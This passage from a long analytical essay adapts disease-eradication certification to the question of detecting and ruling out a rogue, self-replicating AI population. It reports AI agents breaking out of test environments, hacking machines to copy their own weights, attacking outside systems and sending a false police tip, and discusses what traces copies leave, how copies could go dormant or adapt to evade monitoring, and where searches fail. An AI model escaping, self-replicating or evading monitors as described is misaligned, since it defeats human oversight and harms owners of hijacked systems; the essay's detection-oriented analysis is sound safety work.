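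The best time to declare eradication was after three years, when the probability of success would be only 69%. Control cost A$160,000 a year, and a premature declaration would cost about six times that, because managers would have to repeat six years of work. Waiting another year without a fox was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the probability of success by more than about 17 percentage points. If a wrong declaration cost 100 times as much as a year's work, it would be best to wait for up to nine years, by which time the probability would exceed 95%.

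The lower estimate covered only the cost of repeating the work. It left out the penguins that returning foxes would kill and the income from almost 500,000 visitors a year who pay to see them. Ramsey and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with the method, since managers often care most about losses they cannot price. They think a fixed threshold such as 95%, though arbitrary, has the advantage of showing everyone how much certainty the managers required.

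The estimate of *p* can matter more than the damage. Regan and colleagues applied their method to bitterweed, an invasive plant, and found that managers should declare it eradicated after three years of surveys that found no plants. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, got 11 years from the same data because they calculated the probability that the weed was still present from past sightings alone, which gave much higher values. A certifying commission would therefore do well to ask for the calculation from more than one model and find out why the answers differ.

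### Watching after the declaration

Certifiers can end an expensive search and keep a cheap one. In the last row of the table, a $2 million search stops being worthwhile when the probability that the infection is still present falls below one in 2,500. A reporting system that cost $100,000 a year and was just as likely to find the infection would be worth keeping until the probability fell to one in 50,000.

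WHO ran a system of this kind for smallpox. On the day the World Health Assembly accepted that the disease had been eradicated, it also adopted 19 recommendations from the Global Commission, including one to maintain the international rumour register that WHO had opened in Geneva in 1978. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes the whole five-year programme as partly a way to allay fears that smallpox might return.

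Between 1980 and 1986 the register received 131 reports of suspected smallpox, all false alarms. Chickenpox accounted for 54, measles for 19 and mistaken news reports for 42, and most of the rest were skin diseases. In November 1984, for example, *Newsweek* listed smallpox among the diseases affecting famine victims in Ethiopia, but health staff there had seen only measles. National authorities handled many more rumours themselves, including about 2,000 in India by 1984.

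In Kenya, a traditional healer died in November 1983, three days after developing a rash. Investigators wondered whether he had once practised variolation and had infected himself with old smallpox material. A laboratory in Atlanta found particles of a herpesvirus, the family that includes the chickenpox virus. His young son had recently had chickenpox. WHO learned of the case on 18 November and heard the result on 21 December, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, which nevertheless praises the case as one diagnosed correctly within a few days. WHO received results within two months for about 70% of the smallpox rumours, and some took six to nine months. If one of the rumours had been true, smallpox could have spread a long way in that time.

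The number of rumours fell from 31 in 1980 to 10 in 1986. Doctors may have become better at recognising other rashes, or fewer of them may still have thought of smallpox. Either way, the false alarms were useful evidence because they showed that some people would still report a suspicious rash.

WHO also kept a reserve of vaccine in case the declaration was wrong. By 1985 the reserve was enough for some 300 million people and cost about $24,000 a year to store and test. Some health officials who doubted the declaration had wanted to start vaccinating after any suspected case, but WHO's guidelines told countries not to vaccinate in response to a rumour until an experienced doctor and a laboratory had both found evidence of smallpox. In 1986 an advisory committee concluded that WHO no longer needed the reserve, but WHO evidently kept some vaccine, because a committee set up in 1990 was still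 overseeing stocks.

In 2018, FAO and WOAH issued a joint action plan for responding if rinderpest returned. Vets still have to report cattle with suspicious signs, though most younger vets have never seen the disease.

Polio will need much closer watching, because most infected people have no symptoms. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's draft strategy, *Sustaining a Polio-free World*, covers the period from certification until ten years after routine use of live vaccine ends, and estimates the cost at $6.9 billion to $8.7 billion. The draft was prepared for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, after governments commented on it in 2025.

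The draft strategy calls for sensitive surveillance to continue indefinitely, partly because the main danger will change. The risk of outbreaks from the vaccine virus should be highest in the two years after routine use of live vaccine stops. Later, the main source may be people with immune deficiencies, who can shed vaccine virus for long periods. After that, the main source will be accidental or deliberate release from laboratories and factories. The strategy assumes that a return of polio will become less likely with time (*p* in the formula falls) but do more damage (*D* rises), as fewer people have immunity in the intestine. Even a small probability may therefore justify continued searching.

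Funding is a weak point in the plan. As of January 2026, the programme was supporting polio work in 18 countries, some of which could not pay for surveillance themselves. The strategy assumes they will need outside funding but does not yet specify who will provide it. If surveillance weakens after certification, the absence of reported cases will become weaker evidence that the virus is gone, just as its return becomes more dangerous.

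Certificates can turn out to be wrong or go out of date. *Aedes aegypti* returned to most of the countries in the Americas that had been certified free of it. No commission has yet had to withdraw a worldwide certificate. If smallpox reappeared, investigators would first need to find its source. A laboratory leak would not contradict the 1980 certification, just as the Birmingham outbreak did not prevent it, but a chain of infection that had continued unnoticed since the 1970s would prove it wrong. For polio, genetic changes in the virus would usually show which had happened, as they did in Borno.

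## What could reveal a rogue AI population

No commission has had to judge whether a rogue AI population is gone, because nobody has publicly reported finding one. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) divided the incidents then in the news, and those that might follow, into four types. AI agents had already broken into other people's computer systems and out of developers' test environments. The other two types, full escape and what Sourbut called insider infiltration, remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

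A lack of reported AI escapes, like a country's report of zero cases of a disease, is only as reliable as the search behind it. How well a search can find rogue AI depends on what traces a running copy leaves and whether anyone can see them.

### From argument to laboratory worm

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered AI agents that earn money, acquire computing power and multiply with no human in charge. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching the equivalent of thousands or millions of people, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Agents that captured 5% of the market in business email scams, for example, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR's researchers disagreed about whether barely capable agents would ever reach a dangerous size, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s, a data-centre chip.

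In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues asked five leading models to obtain resources, copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy on new hardware and keep it running there. The models succeeded at many parts of this process but did not pose a credible threat. In the third quarter of 2025 the best models were still much better at getting money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

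By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence of self-replication in a laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the nonprofit Palisade Research, described an agent that hacked a machine, moved its own weights there and started a copy, which then did the same to the next machine. Earlier demonstrations had given the agent access to the target. Over 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that ran on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33%.

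Like an infection, a worm population grows if each copy leaves more than one new copy on average, so a worm can spread even when most of its attacks fail. Import AI (2026) described a separate laboratory test in which an AI worm's full attack succeeded about 37% of the time. At that rate, a copy that attacked three machines would leave about 1.1 new copies on average, and the population would grow as long as it kept finding machines as vulnerable as those in the test.

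Anthropic's researchers then looked at cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the experiments behind the company's October warning about household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) could already do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. The researchers had made the task easier by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

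These results make some recent assessments out of date. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they examined gave conflicting results. But their review covered models released up to mid-2025, before any had spread by hacking from one machine to another. Their criticism that laboratory settings are artificial still applies, since nobody has shown how such a worm would fare against well-defended networks.

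A population could also start inside a developer's own data centre. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the agents they used internally in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. It also acknowledged that companies could have withdrawn without anyone being told, and that it had left out some unflattering claims partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

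According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR did not think these agents could have hidden a large rogue deployment from "an active investigation by the company". This judgment about surveillance sensitivity applies only where someone has begun to investigate.

### What a copy needs and who could see it

A running copy needs chips, electricity, storage, a network connection, and a way to pay for these or take them. Meeting each need leaves a trace with somebody.

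| What the copy needs | Trace it leaves | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A rented server, or a slow and busy device | Cloud firm, device owner |
| Electricity | Higher power use | Whoever pays the bill, power company |
| Storage | A file of weights, often several gigabytes | Device owner, security software |
| Network connection | Probing of other machines, large transfers | Internet provider, network manager |
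| Money or stolen access | Payments, strange logins, complaints of fraud | Payment firm, account holder |
| Someone else's model, if it has no weights of its own | A stream of requests to that model | The firm that hosts the model |

The size of the electrical trace depends greatly on the hardware. A data-centre chip running at its full 400 watts uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, more than a typical British home. The 10,000 H100s in METR's analysis would need about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 20,000 British homes use. A power company would certainly know about a customer of that size, though not what the chips were computing. A TV box drawing 10 watts would add about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour a day, which its owner would hardly notice on a bill. In 2024 METR was concerned with clusters of powerful chips, but the population to worry about now includes much smaller machines.

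An AI that copies itself to another computer produces network traffic. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film. Sending it over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take half an hour. Cybersecurity experts noted in *‘No one has done this in the wild’* that Palisade's agents produced detectable amounts of network traffic. But someone has to look at the traffic to notice the copying, and many households never examine what their devices send.

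Some agents could copy themselves without moving any weights. Agents built with OpenClaw, a software framework, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, and *Personality self-replicators* (2026) describes how such an agent might copy those files elsewhere and start the copy. The transfer would be 90,000 times smaller than in the last example. But the copy would have to send requests to a model, so whoever hosted that model could see everything the copy asked of it, and those requests may leave a larger trace than the transfer.

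Zhou and Freeman mention a similar possibility for models that do have their own weights. A worm could download the weights from a public website at each new machine instead of carrying them. The website would then have a record of those downloads, mixed in with the downloads of ordinary users.

Money is harder to follow because people already commit the crimes a rogue AI might use to get it. A company that lost money to an AI's email scam would report a scam, and the bank would look for a human criminal. Mining cryptocurrency puts a heavy load on chips, but cloud firms have long dealt with people who mine on stolen accounts. In December 2025, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. A cloud firm that saw only the load on its chips could not have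 told this apart from ordinary theft. It would have seen the evidence but blamed the wrong cause, as happened with smallpox at the Salt Lake refugee camp.

Most of those who could see a trace of a rogue AI are therefore looking for something else. Payment firms look for fraud, and cloud firms look for abuse and unpaid bills. A customer who pays on time and runs a language model looks ordinary. This makes Anthony Aguirre's scenario hard to detect, because in it a system runs on outside hardware without the knowledge of the people paying for it.

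AI developers are mainly the ones who look for dangerous AI behaviour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that detection relied on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. Monitoring can work well for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including fraud and hacking, that the company found and disrupted over eight months. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, where its developer cannot monitor it. The RAND study warned that people could use and alter such models with little oversight.

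Somani and colleagues also recommended that governments share more information and track computing resources. Cloud firms would be the obvious place to start, since they know who rents their chips. Tracking large chip purchases would do little to reveal a rogue AI population running on TV boxes.

### What would count as a case

Counting rogue copies requires a definition of a case. A case could be a single running installation of an AI model that no person controls and that can make further copies of itself. As with rinderpest, it would help to separate suspected cases from confirmed ones. A model running on a machine whose owner did not install it would be a suspected case. Investigators could confirm it by recovering the model and checking the machine's records to establish that nobody was directing it.

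The second step would be hard, because an AI worm that a criminal was still steering would leave much the same files on the victim's machine as one that nobody controlled. Sceptics quoted in ABC News drew a related distinction after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. One of them, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, called the episode negligence by OpenAI. By the definition above the attack was not a case, because OpenAI was still running the agents and could switch them off. Treating every break-in as a case would give a high count but little evidence of whether a rogue population existed.

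The same attack shows why installations are a better unit than agents for judging whether anything is left. The first public account described one or two agents. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One installation can run many agents at once, so the number of agents could rise a hundredfold without any new copy of the model.

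Nobody has measured the share of rogue AI copies that ever do something a person notices, which is the equivalent of polio's paralysis ratio. Researchers could estimate the polio ratio because they could count infections without relying on paralysis, for example by testing blood for antibodies. For rogue AI, there is no known population to study and no way to count one that doesn't rely on people noticing what the copies do.

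A rogue AI population could reach almost any size before it was noticed, depending on what the copies were doing. If one copy in ten did something noticeable, a population of 29 would have a 95% chance of being noticed at least once. If one in 1,000 did, it would take about 3,000 copies to reach the same chance. Worms that destroy data are among the easiest to notice, since the victims find out immediately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 survey about worms of this kind, in which the forecasters' median estimate of total yearly damage was tens of billions of dollars if AI made advanced attacks widely available. A copy that did nothing except keep running would be much harder to notice, and a dormant one would be harder still.

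Even a good estimate of the ratio would be less useful than the one for polio, because the figures of 29 and 3,000 assume that each copy has an independent chance of being noticed. This is roughly true of children infected with polio, because they differ from one another. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they are likely to behave alike in similar circumstances. If one stays quiet on a certain kind of device, most of the others on such devices may too, and 3,000 copies would then be little easier to notice than ten.

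The ratio could also change. Each type of poliovirus paralyses a fairly stable share of the people it infects, and monitoring does not affect that share. AI models, however, sometimes behave differently when they are being tested, as Somani and colleagues noted. A ratio measured in a laboratory might therefore not apply outside it, and a new model would need a new measurement.

### How long recent incidents went unnoticed

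No rogue AI population is known, so the closest data on detection delay come from incidents in which developers' own agents interfered with outside systems. Three such incidents from 2026 have rough dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a cybersecurity test | January | August | About 7 months |
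| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | July | September | About 2 months |

The Medicare portal held data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The three-month delay is an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, because it includes any time the company then took to tell the government. The delay is better evidence about the portal's own defences, since its operators evidently did not raise the alarm in that time.

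Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). This trace reached a human institution directly and was marked as spam. That was reasonable for a worthless tip, but it removed any chance that the police would discover its source. Anthropic found the tip about two months later.

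The January incident took longest to find, although Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its agents did. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's September assessment, that search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident, the January one, in it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Like polio surveillance in Borno, the first search failed because it used the wrong list of places to look, which more careful searching could not have fixed.

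These delays are probably shorter than is typical for such incidents, because the table includes only those that somebody has found. If an agent did something in January 2026 that nobody had discovered by December, the delay would already be eleven months, but the incident would not be in the table.

More importantly, all three incidents involved a developer's own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI were running them and had records they could search once they had a reason to. If a copy were running on a hijacked TV box, nobody who might search its transcripts would have them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how long copies on unwatched machines would go unnoticed, though they show that two or three months can pass even when conditions for detection are much better.

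Delays of that length would matter if a population were growing. Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million in two months, though real growth would slow as vulnerable devices ran out. Growth would also make the population easier to detect, because a million devices probing their neighbours produce far more traffic than one. Network operators might well notice within those two months. A population that had stopped growing, or had never grown much, would be harder to find.

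### Counting Conficker

Computer worms are the closest thing to a self-copying AI population that people have tried to count and remove. Conficker appeared in November 2008, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before, and infected millions of machines.

Investigators could count infected machines because of how the worm received instructions. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of internet addresses and tried to contact them to check for new instructions from the worm's makers. Security researchers worked out the calculation, registered the addresses first and recorded which machines contacted them, a technique known as a *sinkhole*. It worked somewhat like smallpox surveillance, since every infected machine that was switched on and connected gave a visible sign each day.

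The sinkhole recorded network addresses rather than individual machines. Fifty infected computers behind one office router showed up as a single address, while a home computer whose internet provider gave it a new address every day showed up as seven in a week. The sinkhole missed machines on isolated networks and those whose firewalls blocked the call. It could also miss later versions of the worm that passed instructions directly from one infected machine to another.

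*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole's records and found nearly a million machines still infected six years after researchers had taken over the addresses, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. Infections fell even more slowly than use of the old version of Windows that many of the infected machines ran. Some internet providers may have decided that an abandoned worm did not justify contacting customers.

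In most respects, Conficker was an easier target than a rogue AI population would be. It could not find new ways into machines, and all its copies tried to make contact according to a rule that outsiders could work out. Investigators might similarly be able to track AI copies that depended on one website for their weights or on one company's model, because the website or the company could count them. Copies that carried their own weights could not be counted this way. Anthropic wanted people to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay", as ABC News reported, and Conficker makes that advice seem reasonable.

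### Warning levels and emergency plans

Governments would need to decide what to do with a suspected case, and in 2025 they had little to guide them. Somani and colleagues found no agreement about which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response. Containment might fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone detected it. The researchers recommended a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests, and channels through which developers' employees could report problems. They also recommended that governments consider making companies report incidents.

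Mandatory reporting would address the delay in telling governments, which was at least part of the problem with the Medicare breach. It would do less for detection, since a company can report only what it has noticed. Polio clinics send reports even when they have seen no cases, which suggests a partial remedy. If a cloud firm regularly reported how many suspicious servers it had examined, even when the number was zero, it would at least show that someone had looked for them.

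A second RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because they favoured incompatible responses to China, terrorists and an AI that nobody controlled. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. The exercise is evidence about how officials reason, but not about how far rogue agents would spread, because its designers chose that. Still, it suggests that the records needed to confirm a case would matter from the first day, well before anyone tried to count the surviving agents.

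The think tank's proposal in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own
- manipulating people
- deception
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

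The proposal sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work.

Of the seven indicators, acquiring resources without permission is the most closely tied to a running copy, because acquiring chips, money or access leaves traces with outsiders. The other six describe how a system behaves towards its overseers. A developer can look for those behaviours in transcripts, but a copy on a hijacked device has no overseers.

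The levels also measure danger rather than population size, much as a health ministry might track how dangerous a virus is and how often laboratories have spilled it. The institute judged that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments or in real use, so the world had passed level 1 on its own scale, although no escaped copy was known. To learn whether anyone was infected, a ministry would still have to send people out to look, and no one has the job of looking for AI copies on unwatched machines.

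## What evidence could justify declaring a rogue AI population gone

Suppose engineers have removed every copy of a rogue AI they could find and seen no sign of another for two years. A commission asked to declare the population gone could use the calculations used to certify disease eradication, but these rely on four assumptions about how infections behave, and AI copies do not fit them well.

| Assumption | Running copies | Dormant copies |
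|---|---|---|
| A chain must keep infecting or die out | Weak: a copy lasts as long as its machine | Fails |
| Infection leaves a lasting mark | Partly holds: records exist, but often not for long | Fails, apart from the file itself |
| The target does not adapt to the search | Doubtful | Holds while the file is untouched, but it may be almost impossible to find |
| Reintroduction is rare | Fails if anyone can download the model | Fails for the same reason |

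### Testing the four assumptions

Smallpox could survive only by infecting somebody new, and each new patient was another chance of detection. A computer can run the same copy of a rogue AI for years without passing it on. The Conficker worm lasted for years on machines that nobody cleaned. A population that never spread would shrink as machines wore out, but slowly. If owners replaced half of the infected machines every three years, 1,000 copies would take about 30 years to dwindle to one.

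A dormant copy needs no electricity and could be a file on a backup drive in a cupboard. The closest parallel in smallpox was the scabs that variolators stored.

Smallpox scars and rinderpest antibodies let investigators look back over years of weak surveillance, as a pockmark survey did in western Africa. A commission on rogue AI probably could not make up for months when nobody was monitoring, because many systems overwrite their logs within weeks or months, and a program that controls a machine can delete them. In the Palisade experiment, in which agents hacked one machine after another, each new copy required transferring about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science. At 20 megabits per second that would take 13 hours. An internet provider could notice such a transfer at the time but might have no record of it a year later.

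AI copies might learn to avoid surveillance. Viruses also change, and vaccination may have favoured mild strains of rinderpest, but polioviruses did not learn where sewage was being sampled. Ordinary worms exploit fixed weaknesses, so patching can stop them, whereas Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that devised a new attack for each machine it encountered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when earlier copies left notes for later ones in Anthropic's tests, small models' success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes were about installation, not hiding, so this is evidence that copies can learn from their predecessors, but not yet that they become harder to find.

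The assumption that the population won't be reintroduced fails most plainly for rogue AI. After 1980 smallpox could have come back only from stored virus, and few places had any. Anyone can download an open-weight model and start a new population, by accident or on purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for people who want to cause a catastrophe. In GovAI's survey, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI had made elite hacking skills widely available. If each month a new population had a 2% chance of appearing and monitoring had a 20% chance of detecting an existing one, the ceiling explained earlier would limit confidence in eradication to about 90%.

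A commission could avoid that ceiling by certifying only that one particular population had ended, as the polio certificate for Africa covers only indigenous virus. It would then need a way to tell a surviving copy from a new release of the same model.

### Two silent years and a dormant copy

Suppose the commission starts with a 50% probability that the population is gone, a 40% probability that copies are still running, and a 10% probability that the only survivors are dormant. Monitoring has a 20% chance each month of detecting the running copies and no chance of detecting dormant ones.

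After 24 months without a detection, the commission multiplies the 40% by 0.8^24, or 0.0047, which leaves 0.0019. The other two figures do not change, because two silent years are exactly what a commission would expect if the population were gone or dormant. The probability that it is gone is therefore

P(gone) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.0019 + 0.10) ≈ 83%

The same division gives 0.3% for running copies and 17% for dormant ones. The probability of a dormant copy has risen from 10%, although nobody has seen any sign of one, because the silence has nearly ruled out running copies and left dormancy as the only serious alternative to eradication. Waiting longer hardly helps, as in the blind-spot calculation for Borno. Another ten silent years would raise the probability that the population is gone only from 83.1% to 83.3%.

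A storage audit could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose inspectors search disks and cloud accounts with a 60% chance of finding a dormant copy if one exists. If they find nothing, the 0.10 falls to 0.04, and the probability that the population is gone rises to about 92%. A single audit would need a 76% chance of finding a dormant copy to raise that probability to 95%, and a 97% chance to raise it to 99%.

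The value of a second audit depends on why the first could fail. If inspectors had access to only 60% of the storage, searching the same disks again would add nothing. If their software recognised only 60% of altered model files, different software might recognise some of the others. If both audits found nothing and their chances of failure were independent, the probability that the population was gone would rise to about 96.5%.

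Dormant copies are also less of a problem if they are likely to start running. If each had a 5% chance of starting each month, and the usual 20% monthly chance of detection once running, 24 months without a detection would bring the probability of absence to about 93% without any audit, and 60 months would bring it to about 99%. But a copy could have instructions to start on a fixed date, and other copies of the same model could have the same instructions. If that date were in year six, 60 months without a detection would be no evidence that the copies were gone.

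The 10% prior also needs evidence. The most useful source is the copies investigators have already captured, which may contain instructions for making backups or records of having made them. Suppose investigators examined 200 captured copies and found no sign of backups. If those copies were typical, probably no more than about 1.5% of all copies made any, but that could still be 150 copies if 10,000 once existed. The captured copies may also be atypical, since a copy careful enough to store a backup might be harder to capture.

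### When detection gets harder

Now ignore dormancy and suppose that the copies learn to avoid monitoring, so that the 20% monthly chance of detection falls by a tenth of its value each month, to 18%, 16.2% and so on. The chance that a surviving population is never found is

0.80 × 0.82 × 0.838 × … ≈ 0.12

Most of this product comes from the early months, since later factors are close to 1. With a prior probability of 50% that the population is gone, the updated probability can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%.

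| Months without a detection | Detection stays at 20% | Detection falls by a tenth each month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79% | 74% |
| 12 | 94% | 82% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 88% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 89% |

Under these assumptions, searching forever would provide about as much evidence as nine and a half months of searching at the original 20%. The ceiling depends heavily on how fast detection declines. It would be nearly 99% if detection fell by a twentieth each month, and 74% if it fell by a fifth.

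The ceiling on the probability of absence disappears if the chance of detection never falls below some minimum. If the monthly chance stopped falling at 2%, perhaps because every running copy has to use some network traffic, 73 months without a detection would bring the probability of absence to 95%. If the chance stayed at 20%, it would take 14 months. A commission would therefore want at least one detection method that copies cannot evade, even a weak one.

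Clean-up could have a similar effect even if no copy learned anything. Suppose the population is equally likely to be a noisy one, with a 36% chance of detection each month, or a quiet one, with a 4% chance, so the average is still 20%. After 24 silent months a noisy population is almost impossible, but a quiet one would have escaped notice 38% of the time. The probability of absence is then 84% instead of 99.5%. Waiting longer does help here, and after 60 silent months the probability of absence is 96%.

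Detections would fall both if a rogue AI population were dying out and if its copies were getting better at hiding. To tell the difference, a commission needs a separate measurement of how well the search works.

### Planted test copies

Investigators could plant harmless test copies without telling the searchers where they are, much as smallpox staff tested laboratory technicians with samples of vaccinia. To test whether searchers can find dormant copies, investigators need only put a marked model file on a disk. To test whether they can find running copies, investigators could use an agent that probes neighbouring machines and downloads files as a rogue copy would, but has no code for copying itself and stops on a fixed date.

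Suppose the testers hide 20 marked files and the auditors find 12. The best estimate of the audit's sensitivity is 60%, as in the dormancy example, but with only 20 files the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. The probability that the population is gone could then be between 88% and 96%. With 200 files and 120 found, that range would narrow to about 91% to 93%. Repeating the test every few months would also show whether detection was getting worse, which matters most if the copies adapt.

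A test copy is useful only to the extent that it resembles a rogue one. Critics have raised a related objection to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers planted a worm on one of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model they tested, reached all eight in four of five trials. According to Nolan, the software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer argued that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed, because the worm had instructions to spread and the target machines did not require a password. Planted copies could mislead in the opposite direction if they are easier to find than copies that have already survived a search.

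The hiding places would be unrepresentative too. Testers would need the owners' permission, and people who volunteer probably look after their devices better than most. Testers would therefore learn little about neglected devices, such as a cheap TV box that its owner has forgotten.

### Tracing the files

A more direct approach is to trace every copy of the model's files. This is most promising for the largest models. According to Nolan, some may have more than five trillion parameters and have to run in data centres. At one byte per parameter, such a model would occupy more than five terabytes and take over 11 hours to move at one gigabit per second. If the developer logged every read of the files and every large transfer out of its network, it could in principle account for each copy.

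A complete account of the model's copies would be much stronger evidence than a lack of detected activity, because it limits where a copy could be. If records showed that only six copies had ever left the building, and investigators recovered all six and established that nobody had copied them further, dormancy would no longer be a serious worry. The records would have to begin before the first copy could have left, and the model must have had no way to alter them.

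They would also have to cover every route. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts. The company had used AI agents for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. A search for missing files might face the same pressures. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments help developers protect model weights, which would make theft harder and a complete account easier to produce.

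File tracing fails for a model that anyone can download, because nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded, shared or modified it. Investigators can search for the file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But changing a single number in the file changes the whole code, so an exact search misses a compressed or slightly retrained version. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so even a search for similar files would miss it.

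The notes that copies leave for one another might provide something like a virus's genetic record. Copying a weights file causes no regular errors, so the weights don't change from year to year as poliovirus does. But if each generation added to its notes, investigators could compare the notes of captured copies to work out which copy came from which. A missing generation would reveal a copy that nobody had found, just as the Borno viruses revealed years of missed infections. The method would fail if copies deleted their notes, and nobody has yet tried it on copies outside a laboratory.

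### Listing the computers

If investigators cannot trace the files, they could list the machines able to run them. If the model needs a data centre, the list might be short enough for people to check every entry.

Small models make the list of computers that could run a rogue AI much longer and harder to define. Nolan describes how Anthropic's researchers divided Gemma 4, a free Google model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but the 15 together ran it slowly. A list of computers powerful enough to run Gemma 4 on their own would have left out all of them.

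An inventory would therefore have to include groups of weak machines that can reach one another. Internet providers could roughly count connected devices but not offline ones, and a dormant copy could be on a disk that nobody had plugged in since the search began. An inventory also shows only where to look. If inspectors could check only 90% of the listed machines, a population on the other 10% would be as hidden as polio was in the inaccessible parts of Borno.

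### Rewards and inspectors

WHO's reward for reporting smallpox relied on people recognising the rash, but few people could recognise an AI copy running on their TV box. A reward for reporting rogue AI would work better for people who see many machines, such as security researchers, repair technicians and staff at cloud firms, or for households if they had a simple program to check their devices.

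A reward for reporting rogue AI would be easier to claim fraudulently than the smallpox reward was. Hardly anybody could have produced a smallpox case to collect $1,000, but anyone with an open-weight model could install a copy on an old laptop and report it. The organisers could pay only for copies they could connect to the known population, for example through its notes. That would exclude most frauds, but also any genuine survivor that had deleted its notes.

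Independent inspectors would be useful mainly inside companies. The smallpox commissions chose which villages to visit, and inspectors of AI developers and cloud firms would need the same freedom to choose servers and read the original logs. Otherwise, they would be checking a company's account of its own search. Protecting employees who report problems, which Somani and colleagues also recommend, would give inspectors a source inside each company. Few governments would let inspectors search everyone's devices at home, so there they would probably have to rely on volunteers and data from manufacturers.

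### What removal would leave unverified

How a government removes a rogue AI population affects how well anyone could check that it was gone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, considers three drastic methods the United States might use alone and at short notice against a catastrophic, worldwide rogue AI.

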